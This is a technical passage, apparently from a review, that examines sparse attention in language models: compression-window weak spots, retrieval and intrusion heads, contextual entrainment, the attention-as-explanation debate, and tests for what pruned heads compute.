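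Dense prefilling may also explain why oracle selection caused no loss in Llama on a RULER task that asks for frequent words (93.17 with either dense attention or oracle selection), since the model could have combined the counts while processing the list. On the harder version with ten words, Llama scored only 1.6 with dense attention, so the score could hardly drop further.

### Compression and the position of a fact

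Some models lose evidence by compressing it, even when no selector drops it. DeepSeek-V4 groups consecutive tokens into windows and stores each window as a smaller set of keys and values. It compresses the text as it processes it, before reaching any later question that determines which details matter.

*Periodic Weak Spots* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) tested whether a fact's position relative to these windows affects retrieval. The researchers built prompts of 128,000 tokens with about 16,000 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key near the middle. They changed the amount of filler around the pairs to shift them by a few tokens. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy differed by up to 40.2 percentage points depending on where the pair fell, and the pattern repeated every four tokens, which is the distance between the start of one window and the next. Further training after pretraining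 narrowed the gaps, but they remained large.

The same effect appeared when DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base completed a piece of code. Zhu and colleagues added a decorative comment above the code and varied the comment's length from 24 to 39 tokens. The model preferred the correct completion at eight lengths and a wrong one at the other eight, switching each time the comment grew by two tokens.

One experiment isolated the effect of compression by training small models with the same design except for how they stored keys and values. In every compressed model, accuracy dropped at regularly spaced positions, with gaps of up to 78 points, compared with at most 6.1 in the dense models. One compressed model nearly matched its dense counterpart in average accuracy but scored only 9.9% at its worst position, compared with 58.4% for the dense model.

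A window boundary can separate a key from its value, but this explains only part of the pattern. In a model with windows of eight tokens, the split happens only when the key is the last token in a window. Accuracy still varied by more than 50 points among the other seven positions.

Zhu and colleagues then knocked out one head at a time by replacing its output with that head's average output over other prompts. In a dense model, each important head mattered about equally wherever the fact was. In the compressed models, many heads mattered mainly when the fact was at a few positions within the window. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, they replaced a whole layer's attention output, and the effects again repeated every four tokens.

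In one small model, three heads had learned to favour the early, middle or late tokens of each window when compressing it. Disabling each head did the most harm at the positions it favoured. In five models with strong preferences, shifting the preferences by one to three positions largely shifted the accuracy pattern too. But learned preferences can't be the only cause of the pattern, because models that simply average the tokens in each window are also less accurate at some positions.

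Moving a text by a few tokens doesn't change which parts are relevant, so distractors don't explain these failures. If a model both compresses and selects, researchers should test each question at every position within a window before attributing a wrong answer to the selector.

### Predicting whether dropping blocks will help

Let A be the model's accuracy with dense attention. With sparse attention, let B be its accuracy when the selector keeps all the evidence, and C its accuracy when the selector misses some. If the selector keeps everything the answer needs in a share R of prompts, then

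sparse accuracy = R × B + (1 − R) × C

As long as B is greater than C, sparse attention is more accurate than dense attention if

R > (A − C) / (B − C)

If B is no higher than A, dropping blocks can't help, however good the selector is. B should come from runs with the sparse method itself, because dropping many small attention weights can lower accuracy even when the selector keeps the evidence.

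Ghaffari and colleagues tried a paragraph filter with GPT-4.1. At 512,000 tokens, accuracy was 57% without the filter. With the filter, it was 71% on questions where all the evidence was kept and 14% on the rest. The filter therefore had to keep all the evidence for more than 75% of the questions to improve overall accuracy. It kept all the evidence for 79%, which is consistent with its small gain.

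When an answer needs several facts, the selector must find all of them. If it finds each of m facts with probability r, independently of the others, R equals rᵐ. The table shows the per-fact recall needed to break even when B is 90% and C is zero.

| Facts needed | Dense accuracy of 80% | Dense accuracy of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 44% |
| 4 | 97% | 82% |
| 16 | 99.3% | 95% |

In practice, a selector that misses one fact in a prompt is more likely to miss others, so the true thresholds for several facts are somewhat lower. Recall in this table is the share of evidence that the selector finds, whereas papers usually report recall of the highest-weighted tokens. The second measure can stand in for the first only if the heads that supply the answer give the evidence high weights.

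No selector can keep everything needed for counting or summarising, so dropping blocks will usually lower accuracy on these tasks unless the model has already combined the information during dense prefilling. Sparse attention is most likely to improve accuracy on questions that need one or two facts from a text so long that dense attention often fails.

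## Tracing the harm from irrelevant context to particular heads

Accuracy scores can show that irrelevant text does harm, but not how. According to the denoising explanation, heads attend to the irrelevant text, and the information they take from it spoils the answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports that a small Qwen3 reasoning model attended far more to irrelevant details in arithmetic problems when its answer was wrong. But the extra attention could be a symptom of the model's difficulty rather than its cause. To tell which, researchers have to change what particular heads do and see whether the answer improves.

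### Heads that retrieve evidence

Researchers first identified the heads that find evidence. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) called these retrieval heads and located them with needle-in-a-haystack tests. A head gets credit for a token in the needle if the model outputs that token while the head's largest attention weight falls on it. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it gets credit for, averaged over many tests. The same heads kept this role after further training on long texts or conversations. The paper also explains that some methods of compressing the context produce factual errors because they disable these heads.

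The score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text.

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) introduced RetMask, a training method that uses retrieval heads. It switches off a model's retrieval heads by setting their outputs to zero, then collects answers to the same prompts from the intact and the damaged model. It trains the intact model to prefer its own answers to the damaged model's. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average HELMET score from 46.4 to 48.7. When the researchers switched off the same number of other heads instead, the score rose only to 47.2, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on choosing retrieval heads.

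RetMask removed no tokens from the context, and its training prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so the model had little chance to learn to ignore long filler. The retrieval scores of the 40 heads that RetMask had switched off rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. A model can therefore improve on long texts because its heads copy evidence more reliably, even when all the distractors remain in the context.

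Qwen3-8B gained only 0.9 points at 128,000 tokens, slightly less than it gained when the researchers switched off random heads. Ma and Okazaki link the difference to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama, a few heads do most of the retrieval, so switching them off produces clearly worse answers to learn from. In Qwen3, other heads can compensate. Their explanation fits the results, but the comparison covers only four models, and Olmo-3-7B-Think's retrieval scores aren't comparable with the others because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

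### Contextual entrainment

Irrelevant text can also affect the answer by making the model more likely to repeat words from that text. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of" after an unrelated sentence or a single random word. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, any word that had appeared in the prompt became more likely as the next token, often by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

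A model can still have almost no chance of choosing a word after that word becomes a hundred times more likely. On questions about capital cities, the distracting city's average rank among possible next tokens rose from about 1,757 to 38, but the correct city's average rank was still 1.

Niu and colleagues then searched Llama-3.1-8B for the heads responsible. They gave each of its 1,024 heads a switch and trained the switches to favour the correct token over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, this selected 36 heads. Switching them off returned the distracting city to an average rank of 1,290. Searches for other kinds of fact selected different sets of 30 to 110 heads, and Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to the task.

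Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, revised that conclusion. They repeated the search in the same model, once for each of 19 kinds of relation, such as an object's colour or the tool used for a job, and once for all of them together. On average, 33 of the 80 heads from the combined search were also in each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. A set found for one relation also worked on unrelated ones, though less well. The entrainment heads seem to include a common core and others that depend on the relation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found entrainment at the level of whole sentences in all seven model families they tested. It was weaker in larger models, and 2 to 4% of the heads controlled it.

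But switching these heads off does more than undo the distraction. Zheng and Shi measured the correct answer's lead over the distracting one in logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The distractor reduced this lead, and switching off the shared heads raised it by 146% of the amount lost. Replacing the heads' final-position outputs with those from a run without the distractor recovered 60% of the loss.

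A test on medical questions suggests why the first method overshoots. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added to each case a sentence that mentioned a wrong option but had no bearing on the patient, such as a remark about a relative's parrot. They searched four models for heads to switch off, and also tried sentences that pointed to the correct option.

| | Sentence points to a wrong option | Sentence points to the correct option |
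|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Selected heads switched off | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Attention to the sentence blocked everywhere | 64.4% | 65.0% |

The four models average about 65% accuracy without an added sentence. Accuracy returned to that level in both cases when all later tokens were blocked from attending to the sentence in every layer and head, as expected if the models ignored it. When only the selected heads were switched off, the models avoided whichever option the sentence mentioned. This avoidance would have looked like resistance to distraction if the test had used only misleading sentences.

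The gain of almost 24 points in the last row of the table is also good evidence that removing a distractor can help. But Hong and colleagues knew which sentence to remove, and had chosen the sentences because they misled another model. Attention did not reliably identify the distractors. When the distractor was a joke or metaphor at the end of the case, blocking the sentence that received the most attention from the answer position raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 39.2% to 54.4%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 36.4% to 33.9%. In Llama, the most-attended sentence was evidently often the distractor, so a selector that keeps text with high attention weights would have kept it.

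### Finding intrusion heads

Entrainment explains only part of the harm. If it makes "computers" more likely after "The capital of Germany is", "Berlin" becomes less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. But the logit of "Berlin" can also fall, and a higher logit for "computers" doesn't explain that.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, investigated this fall in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL. They ran each query alone and again after an irrelevant prefix, either a sentence of about 12 tokens or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100. Some queries asked for a fact the model had learned in training, and others asked it to work out who received an object in a short story. In their running example, the prefix "Computers are useful" lowers the logit of the answer, "Berlin", by 1.1, while a prefix that states the answer raises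 it by 4.8.

The model keeps its information about Germany. Feed-forward layers add associated facts at the token "Germany", and the prefix left that signal effectively unchanged. Some heads also put almost no attention on the prefix. In the middle layers, the heads that attended most to a stated answer put 19 to 27% of their attention on it, but only about 1% on unrelated filler.

To find the heads that the prefix does disturb, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head an intrusion score:

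s(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, cᵢ − c′ᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, and aᵢ is the share of its attention that the head puts on the prefix at the prompt's last token, where the model predicts the answer. The head's direct contribution to the answer's logit is cᵢ for the query alone and c′ᵢ with the prefix. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the prefix and its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that example adds 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09 to the sum before averaging. A head that puts no attention on the prefix scores zero, however much its contribution falls.

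The high-scoring heads are the intrusion heads. The score identifies heads where reading the prefix coincides with the loss, but doesn't prove that the reading caused it. The direct contribution also measures only how well the head's output aligns with the answer, and leaves out any effect through later layers.

In four of the models, at least 14 of the top 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the layers. None of Llama's 20 were among Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. That is weak evidence that the two groups are distinct, since random sets of these sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. In each model, the top 20 intrusion heads and the top 20 retrieval heads had three to six heads in common, while random lists would share fewer than one on average.

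### What the prefix adds and what the query loses

Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output into a part from the prefix (P) and a part from everything else (U). The table shows how a short prefix changed the direct contributions of 20 intrusion heads, which the researchers chose after excluding the 40 strongest retrieval heads.

| Model | Support for the answer: total change | From the prefix | Support for the distractor: total change | From the prefix |
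|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | +2.32 | +2.19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | +2.21 | +1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | +7.08 | +5.22 |

The prefix's part of the heads' output favours the prefix's own words but barely opposes the answer. The answer loses support because the heads contribute less from the query. In the earlier two-dimensional examples of how dropped tokens change a head's output, the prefix's part resembles the sideways component rather than the one pointing away from the answer.

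One possible reason is dilution, since attention to the prefix reduces attention to other tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the prefix gained 0.25 of the heads' attention, of which 0.09 came from the words that specify the requested information. But in Llama and Mistral, the prefix gained about 0.1, nearly all of it from the attention sink on the first token. The query kept almost the same total weight in these models, so the loss must come from a shift of attention within the query or from changes in the query's own vectors.

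The distractor columns suggest that the query's vectors had changed. In Mistral, only a third of the added support for the distractor came from the prefix. Most of the rest came from words in the query. These words follow the prefix, so their vectors could have picked up its content in earlier layers.

Kukreja and colleagues also compared the irrelevant prefixes with neutral filler of the same length. Against this baseline, the irrelevant prefixes still promoted distractors, but much of the difference in support for the answer disappeared. Some of the lost support therefore seems to come from having any text before the query, regardless of its content.

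### Masking the intrusion heads

The simplest remedy is to block these heads' attention from the last position to the prefix. This removes P and enlarges U, as happens when a selector drops tokens. Kukreja and colleagues separated the two effects by applying each one alone to the 20 heads. The table shows the change in the log-probability of the correct answer when the prompt has a long prefix. An increase of 0.277 makes the answer about 32% more probable.

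| Model | Remove P only | Enlarge U only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.016 | +0.029 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.064 | +0.035 | −0.016 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.051 | +0.013 | +0.064 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.156 | +0.139 | +0.277 |

In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, the two oldest models, removing the prefix's contribution and enlarging the rest both made the answer more probable. In the other three, the removal alone made the answer slightly less probable, and Mistral's small gain came from enlarging the rest. An improvement after masking therefore does not by itself show that the removed content was harmful.

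*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) reports that, in a memory task where models compare letters, sharpening the attention of the three most important heads barely helped, while removing information about the distracting letters from the heads' outputs helped more.

The effects of masking look much larger on four question-answering tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC add irrelevant statements to school mathematics problems. HotpotQA adds unrelated paragraphs to the two paragraphs that contain the evidence, and PubMedQA adds unrelated abstracts to a medical one. Kukreja and colleagues used factual recall to choose about ten intrusion heads per model, excluding retrieval heads, and used the same intrusion heads on every task. The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

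| Task | About 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked | Final state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking 20 heads recovered only about half as much as masking ten, probably because the larger set includes heads that also retrieve evidence. But when Llama could answer the query from its training alone, masking 20 heads helped more, raising the answer's logit by 0.15 compared with about 0.01 for masking ten. This is probably because blocking retrieval heads does little harm when the context contains nothing to retrieve.

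The last column comes from replacing the whole residual stream at the final position with its value from a run without the distractors. With two layers left, the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so a recovery of 98% shows that the damage is present in that state but hardly narrows down where it began.

The 57% average also needs checking. On PubMedQA, the recovery from masking ten heads falls from 63% to 45% when all the interventions are compared on the same conditions. The HotpotQA scores are stranger. Without distractors, the average over the four models is 63.5%.

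| Added paragraphs | No intervention | About 10 heads masked | Final state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.5% | 42.0% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 25.0% | 50.8% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 20.5% | 48.8% | 56.0% |

Masking barely changed accuracy with four added paragraphs but doubled it with six, and the masked models did better with six than with four. Extra distractors shouldn't help, so something else may differ between the runs. Without masking, all the individual scores are multiples of 2%, as expected with 50 questions, but many of the masked scores are not. If the masked models answered a different set of questions, easier questions could explain some of the apparent recovery.

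Selective masking also depends on knowing where the distractors are. Masking the 20 non-retrieval heads hardly affected the answer when a prefix contained only useful evidence. But when irrelevant text and evidence appeared together, masking both the text and the evidence in those heads made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

### Harm that reaches the answer through other tokens

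Masking the last position's attention to a prefix can't undo the prefix's effects in earlier layers. Kukreja and colleagues showed this with two interventions on the same heads in the middle third of the layers. Replacing the heads' outputs at the last position with those from a run without the prefix reversed 41 to 90% of the drop in the answer's logit in four of the five models. Masking those heads' direct attention to the prefix raised the logit by at most 0.17.

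Qwen was the exception. The short prefix raised its answer's logit to begin with, and after the long one, replacing the outputs restored nothing.

Masking corrects less than replacing the head's output. With the mask in place, a head still reads the query's tokens, whose vectors may already contain information from the prefix, and still computes its own query vector from a state the prefix has affected. Replacing the output corrects for all of this, but it also brings in any information about the answer from the clean run, so it can't show which tokens the harm passed through. It also doesn't separate harmful context from useful context. When the prefix stated the answer, the same replacement removed 33 to 87% of the benefit.

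Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, tested one such route by giving Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, one relevant image and five irrelevant ones. The model lost 13.1 points, and telling it which image to use recovered only 2.3 of them, so most of the errors didn't come from choosing the wrong image. The position that produces the answer gave over 90% of its attention to text, and the five extra images raised its average attention to images only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

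The question's tokens attended to the irrelevant images much more. When Huynh and colleagues stopped text tokens from reading those images in layers 9 to 17, the model corrected 47% of the errors that the images had caused and lost only 5% of its correct answers. Blocking attention between images in the same layers corrected 10% of those errors and lost 57% of the correct answers. The irrelevant images therefore affected the answer mostly through the question's tokens, although this evidence comes from one model and a different kind of input.

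This may explain why Hong and colleagues' blocking worked so well, since it stopped every later token from attending to the distractor in any layer. A sparse attention method can keep irrelevant text out of the question's vectors only if it is already dropping blocks when the model processes the question.

Intrusion heads may matter less in the long prompts that sparse attention is designed for. Kukreja and colleagues tested individual heads with prefixes of at most 300 tokens, and the fall in the answer's logit levelled off at about 50 tokens, whereas dilution keeps growing as the context gets longer. In many of these tests, the answer came from the model's training, so the prompt contained no evidence for the heads to find. The whole prefix was also irrelevant, so the researchers knew exactly what to mask. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, a selector has to find the distractors first, and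 the heads it would protect may be the same ones that need to read the evidence.

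## Inferring what a head computes from the tokens it can do without

Kukreja and colleagues knew which text was irrelevant and tested what particular heads did with it. If a model keeps its accuracy after losing most of its tokens, that shows only that the kept tokens suffice for the task. Papers on sparse attention often instead infer from this result that the lost tokens were irrelevant and that the kept ones show what the heads compute, but each of these claims needs its own test.

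| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The kept tokens suffice for this task | Accuracy holds on a large enough set of questions |
| The model reaches its answers in the same way | The dense and sparse runs agree on individual answers, including wrong ones |
| A head passes on the same information | Its dense and sparse outputs are similar when it receives the same inputs |
| A particular head doesn't need the dropped tokens | Masking them in that head alone leaves the answers unchanged |
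| The dropped tokens had no effect | Restoring them, a few at a time, changes nothing |
| Attention weight measures importance | Removing high-weight tokens changes the output more than removing low-weight ones |

The two runs can get equal scores while answering many questions differently, so the second test compares them question by question. Shared errors are especially informative because, with four options per question, two unrelated wrong answers match only about a third of the time. If the runs choose the same wrong option in 90% of the cases where both fail, they probably reach their answers in much the same way.

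The test of head outputs needs identical inputs because pruning an early layer changes the queries, keys and values in later ones. Masking one head at a time can miss heads that do the same job. If two heads both copy the evidence, the model can still answer correctly when either one is masked, so researchers also need to mask heads in groups. Restoring tokens together can reveal effects that no single token has. In Llama, vAttention recovered most of the accuracy lost under oracle selection by adding back a random sample of low-weight tokens.

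### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before large language models were common, researchers argued about what attention weights show. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and build a vector at each position. A single attention layer then weights these vectors to produce an answer. If the weights explained the answer, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give different answers.

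Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was only 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For newsgroup posts classified as hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times.

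In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed learned attention by giving every position the same weight. On a news task, this lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights added little there. On a task that identified diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. A study of sparse attention uses a random selector as a similar baseline.

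In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the recurrent model's attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights, which evidently contained useful information about the words. They then trained whole models to match the original predictions with different weights. They succeeded, but these weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. With the new weights, the simpler network scored only 0.700 on film reviews, though on a task about types of anaemia it did as well as with the original weights.

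Later papers narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that requiring a second model to repeat the first one's mistakes pushes the second model towards similar attention weights, so this test may understate how many alternatives exist. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method did not produce clearly different weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Alternatives may therefore have been easy to find partly because the classification tasks had only two possible answers.

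Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out a simpler problem in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so they proposed measuring the length of the product:

‖aⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

where f(xⱼ) is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.1, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3. This explains how an attention sink can have a large weight and add almost nothing. Length still leaves out direction, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone later included in their measure.

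Sparse weights don't remove the difficulty, because the vector at each position also contains information from other positions. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation between weights and importance rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) measured this mixing with an entropy score, which is 0 if a single input word determines a position's vector and 1 if all the words influence it equally. In small transformers, the score ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.72 with a function that sets many weights to zero. Attending to only a few positions therefore didn't mean that only a few words influenced the result.

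Meister and colleagues also report that making attention sparser spread importance over more of the input. The evidence for this claim is unclear, because they say a higher value of their sparsity setting means sparser attention, but then report that importance is less spread out as the value rises. Their result on mixing doesn't depend on this claim, and it applies directly to methods that drop tokens only after dense prefilling.

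### What oracle selection assumes

Oracle selection can't test whether attention weight measures importance, because keeping the tokens with the highest weights already assumes that it does. Even if accuracy holds, a different set of tokens might do as well or better. A test would have to compare the highest-weight tokens with tokens ranked another way, such as by the effect of removing them.

Wang, Razanajato and colleagues (2026) are careful about this limit in *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?*. When their oracle kept 1,024 tokens per query from a context of 128,000, four large Qwen models scored within 0.63 points of dense attention on tasks modelled on RULER. One scored 0.16 points higher, which they treat as a match. They note that a set of tokens chosen for the task itself could differ from the set with the most attention. They don't report how much attention the kept tokens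 held or how far the heads' outputs moved, so their results show that the kept tokens suffice but show little about individual heads.

The same oracle averages the weights over all the heads in a layer, so every head uses the same tokens. Suppose one of 32 heads gives the evidence token a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, for an average of 0.028. The averages of all the tokens add up to 1, so at most 35 tokens can have an average that high, and a budget of 1,024 tokens always keeps the evidence. But if that one head gives a token only 0.02 and the others give it none, the average is about 0.0006, and up to 1,600 tokens could rank as high or higher. The oracle might then drop a token that mattered for that head. In both cases, the kept set describes any one head poorly, because it includes many tokens that would not have been selected from that head's weights alone.

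Sharing a selection among queries also makes it harder to tell how many tokens each query needs. When each query had its own 256 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B stayed within 0.56 points of its dense score of 96.46. When 64 consecutive queries shared 256 tokens, its score fell to 79.44, and returning to 96.62 took 2,048 shared tokens. A reader who saw only the shared results could conclude that each query needs about 2,000 tokens, when most of those tokens serve the other queries in the group.

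### Sorting heads by how much context they need

Instead of asking which tokens a model needs, some researchers ask which heads need distant tokens at all. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, answer this from the model's weights, without running any text through it. A head's query and key matrices together determine which features of one token match which features of another:

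M = W_Kᵀ W_Q

The singular values of M measure the strength of the separate directions in which queries and keys can match. Yang and colleagues divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pₖ, and calculate the effective rank:

r = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

If four directions are equally strong, r is 4. If one has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, r is about 1.2. Heads with a low effective rank tended to attend further back in the text. Yang and colleagues call these retrieval heads and the others streaming heads, because the others attend mostly to the first and most recent tokens.

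To test this ranking, the researchers limited more and more heads in Llama-3.1-8B to the first 128 and last 256 tokens, then asked the model for a passkey hidden in 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell little when they started with the heads of highest effective rank, but collapsed when they started with those of lowest rank. They also ran LongBench with half the heads limited in this way, choosing those heads either by effective rank or at random.

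| Heads with the full context | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, average | Llama, synthetic tasks | Llama, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48.65 | 39.10 | 67.43 | 52.79 |
| Half with the lowest effective rank | 47.55 | 38.78 | 64.95 | 54.58 |
| Random half | 30.89 | 29.53 | 31.83 | 52.88 |
| Half with the highest effective rank | 23.31 | 21.45 | 8.84 | 47.84 |

The small loss in the second row would be much weaker evidence without the random and reversed choices, which show that the model depends more on one half's access to distant text than on the other's. In the code column, however, a random half does as well as all the heads, so code completion seems to need little distant context, and the 1.8-point gain with the chosen half is weak evidence of filtering.

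Yang and colleagues decided in advance to label half the heads as retrieval heads, so the experiment doesn't show that half of them are. They also averaged the effective ranks of heads that share keys and values and gave the whole group one label, so a retrieval head can get the wrong label because of the other heads in its group. When they used the group's highest rank instead of the average, Llama's average score fell from 47.55 to 45.82.

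In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) let only 15% of heads read the full context. To find these heads, they put the same passage at the start and end of a long document and measured how much attention each head sent from the later copy to the earlier one. The other heads read only the first four tokens and the latest 8,192. The proportion of heads that need the full context depends on how much the others can read, and fewer need it here partly because the 8,192-token window is much longer than the one Yang and colleagues used.

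The number of tokens a retrieval head needs also varies between queries. For a query about a hidden fact, two tokens held 96.6% of a head's attention. For another query, the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, the head spread its attention over many related words, and it took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90% of it. An average of 2% of the context would describe neither query, so it would be a poor summary of what the head does.

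Zhou and colleagues train their selector to reproduce the dense attention weights, then train the sparse model for about 600 steps to match the original's output probabilities, which is a stricter goal than matching its average accuracy. They call this minimal surgery. Because the selector imitates dense attention, its success is no stronger evidence than an oracle's that high-weight tokens are relevant.

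### Tracing long contexts with Stream

Sparse attention can also make a model easier to study. Storing every head's attention weights for a text of 100,000 tokens would take terabytes of memory. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Stream* with a search that repeatedly splits the text into smaller stretches and keeps the best matches, until each head has k blocks of keys for each block of queries. They then look for the smallest k at which the model still produces its original next two tokens. The method needs no training, so the links it prunes belong to the original model.

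Stream removed 97 to 99% of the attention links in a small reasoning model's written reasoning, and 90 to 96% in needle tests with Gemma 3 1B. In one needle test with 1,000 tokens, the model found the needle when each query block kept six blocks of keys, but not when each kept three. Rosser and colleagues subtracted the smaller set of links from the larger one and drew the remaining paths between the needle and the answer. One path passed through two blocks in the middle of the text, and another through the last few blocks.

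The map gives researchers a short list of links to test, but the subtraction doesn't show which of them mattered. In every head that Stream pruned, the successful run had twice as many key blocks per query as the failed one, and a few of the added links may have been enough for it to succeed. Adding the links to the failed run one at a time would identify those few. Rosser and colleagues say that they make no causal claims based on Stream and that it leaves out the feed-forward layers. They also acknowledge that matching two tokens is a rough criterion, although the model usually reproduced its whole answer once it met that criterion.

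### Training a model to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, go further and train a finished model to use as few attention links as possible. Each link gets a gate that is either open or closed, and the model learns from its queries and keys how likely each gate is to open. Training solves

minimise Σₗ E|Aₗ| subject to CE ≤ τ

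where |Aₗ| is the number of open gates in layer l, E is its expected value, CE is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and τ is the largest error allowed. When the error is below the limit, training puts more pressure on closing gates. When the error rises above it, training puts more weight on prediction.

The gates act after the softmax, so closing one removes a token's contribution without enlarging the others. A head can also close all its gates, so it has less need for an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2 model, attention to the first token fell to about zero in the later layers.

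GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its error also rose slightly, from 2.25 to about 2.29. The GPT-2 texts had only 64 tokens, so a head used at most one link for every seven queries on average. To test longer texts, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data, with a context of 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links. It scored 0.919 on a needle test, compared with 0.918 for the dense version, and 0.922 on passkey retrieval, compared with 0.925. These results, which Draye and colleagues call preliminary, show no sign that removing more than 99% of the links improved retrieval.

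The sparse models had much smaller circuits. A circuit here is the smallest set of components, found by ranking them one by one, that preserves 90% of the model's preference for the right answer when the researchers freeze everything else. For copying a sequence of letters, the circuit in GPT-2 shrank from 61 heads to 9. On the other tasks, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The drop in heads is more informative than the drop in links, because the training objective closed over 99% of the sparse models' links, which partly explains why their circuits have fewer.

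Draye and colleagues don't present these circuits as a description of the original model. They compared the most important heads in dense and sparse GPT-2 on two tasks and found an overlap of 40 to 50%. How this compares with chance depends on how many heads they compared. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 20 would overlap by 14% on average, and two sets of 60 by 42%. For individual links, the overlap was only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that training reorganised the computation rather than only removing unimportant links.

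The sparse circuit therefore mainly describes a new model with similar behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as this approach's main limitation. The circuit is useful to someone who intends to use the new model, but it is a hypothesis about the original dense model. Testing it requires switching off the same heads in the dense model and checking whether the same behaviour disappears.

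### One case from start to finish

Suppose a dense-trained model correctly answers 350 of 500 questions about texts of 32,000 tokens, and 370 when a selector limits each head to 640 tokens, or 2%. A researcher wants to claim that one particular head had been attending to noise. The table gives invented results for each test and the strongest claim the researcher could make after it.

| Step | Result | What may be said |
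|---|---|---|
| Compare individual answers | 35 become right and 15 become wrong (p = 0.007) | The gain is unlikely to be chance, and 2% of the tokens suffice for most questions that the model can answer |
| Let each head read a random 2% | 290 correct | The choice of tokens matters |
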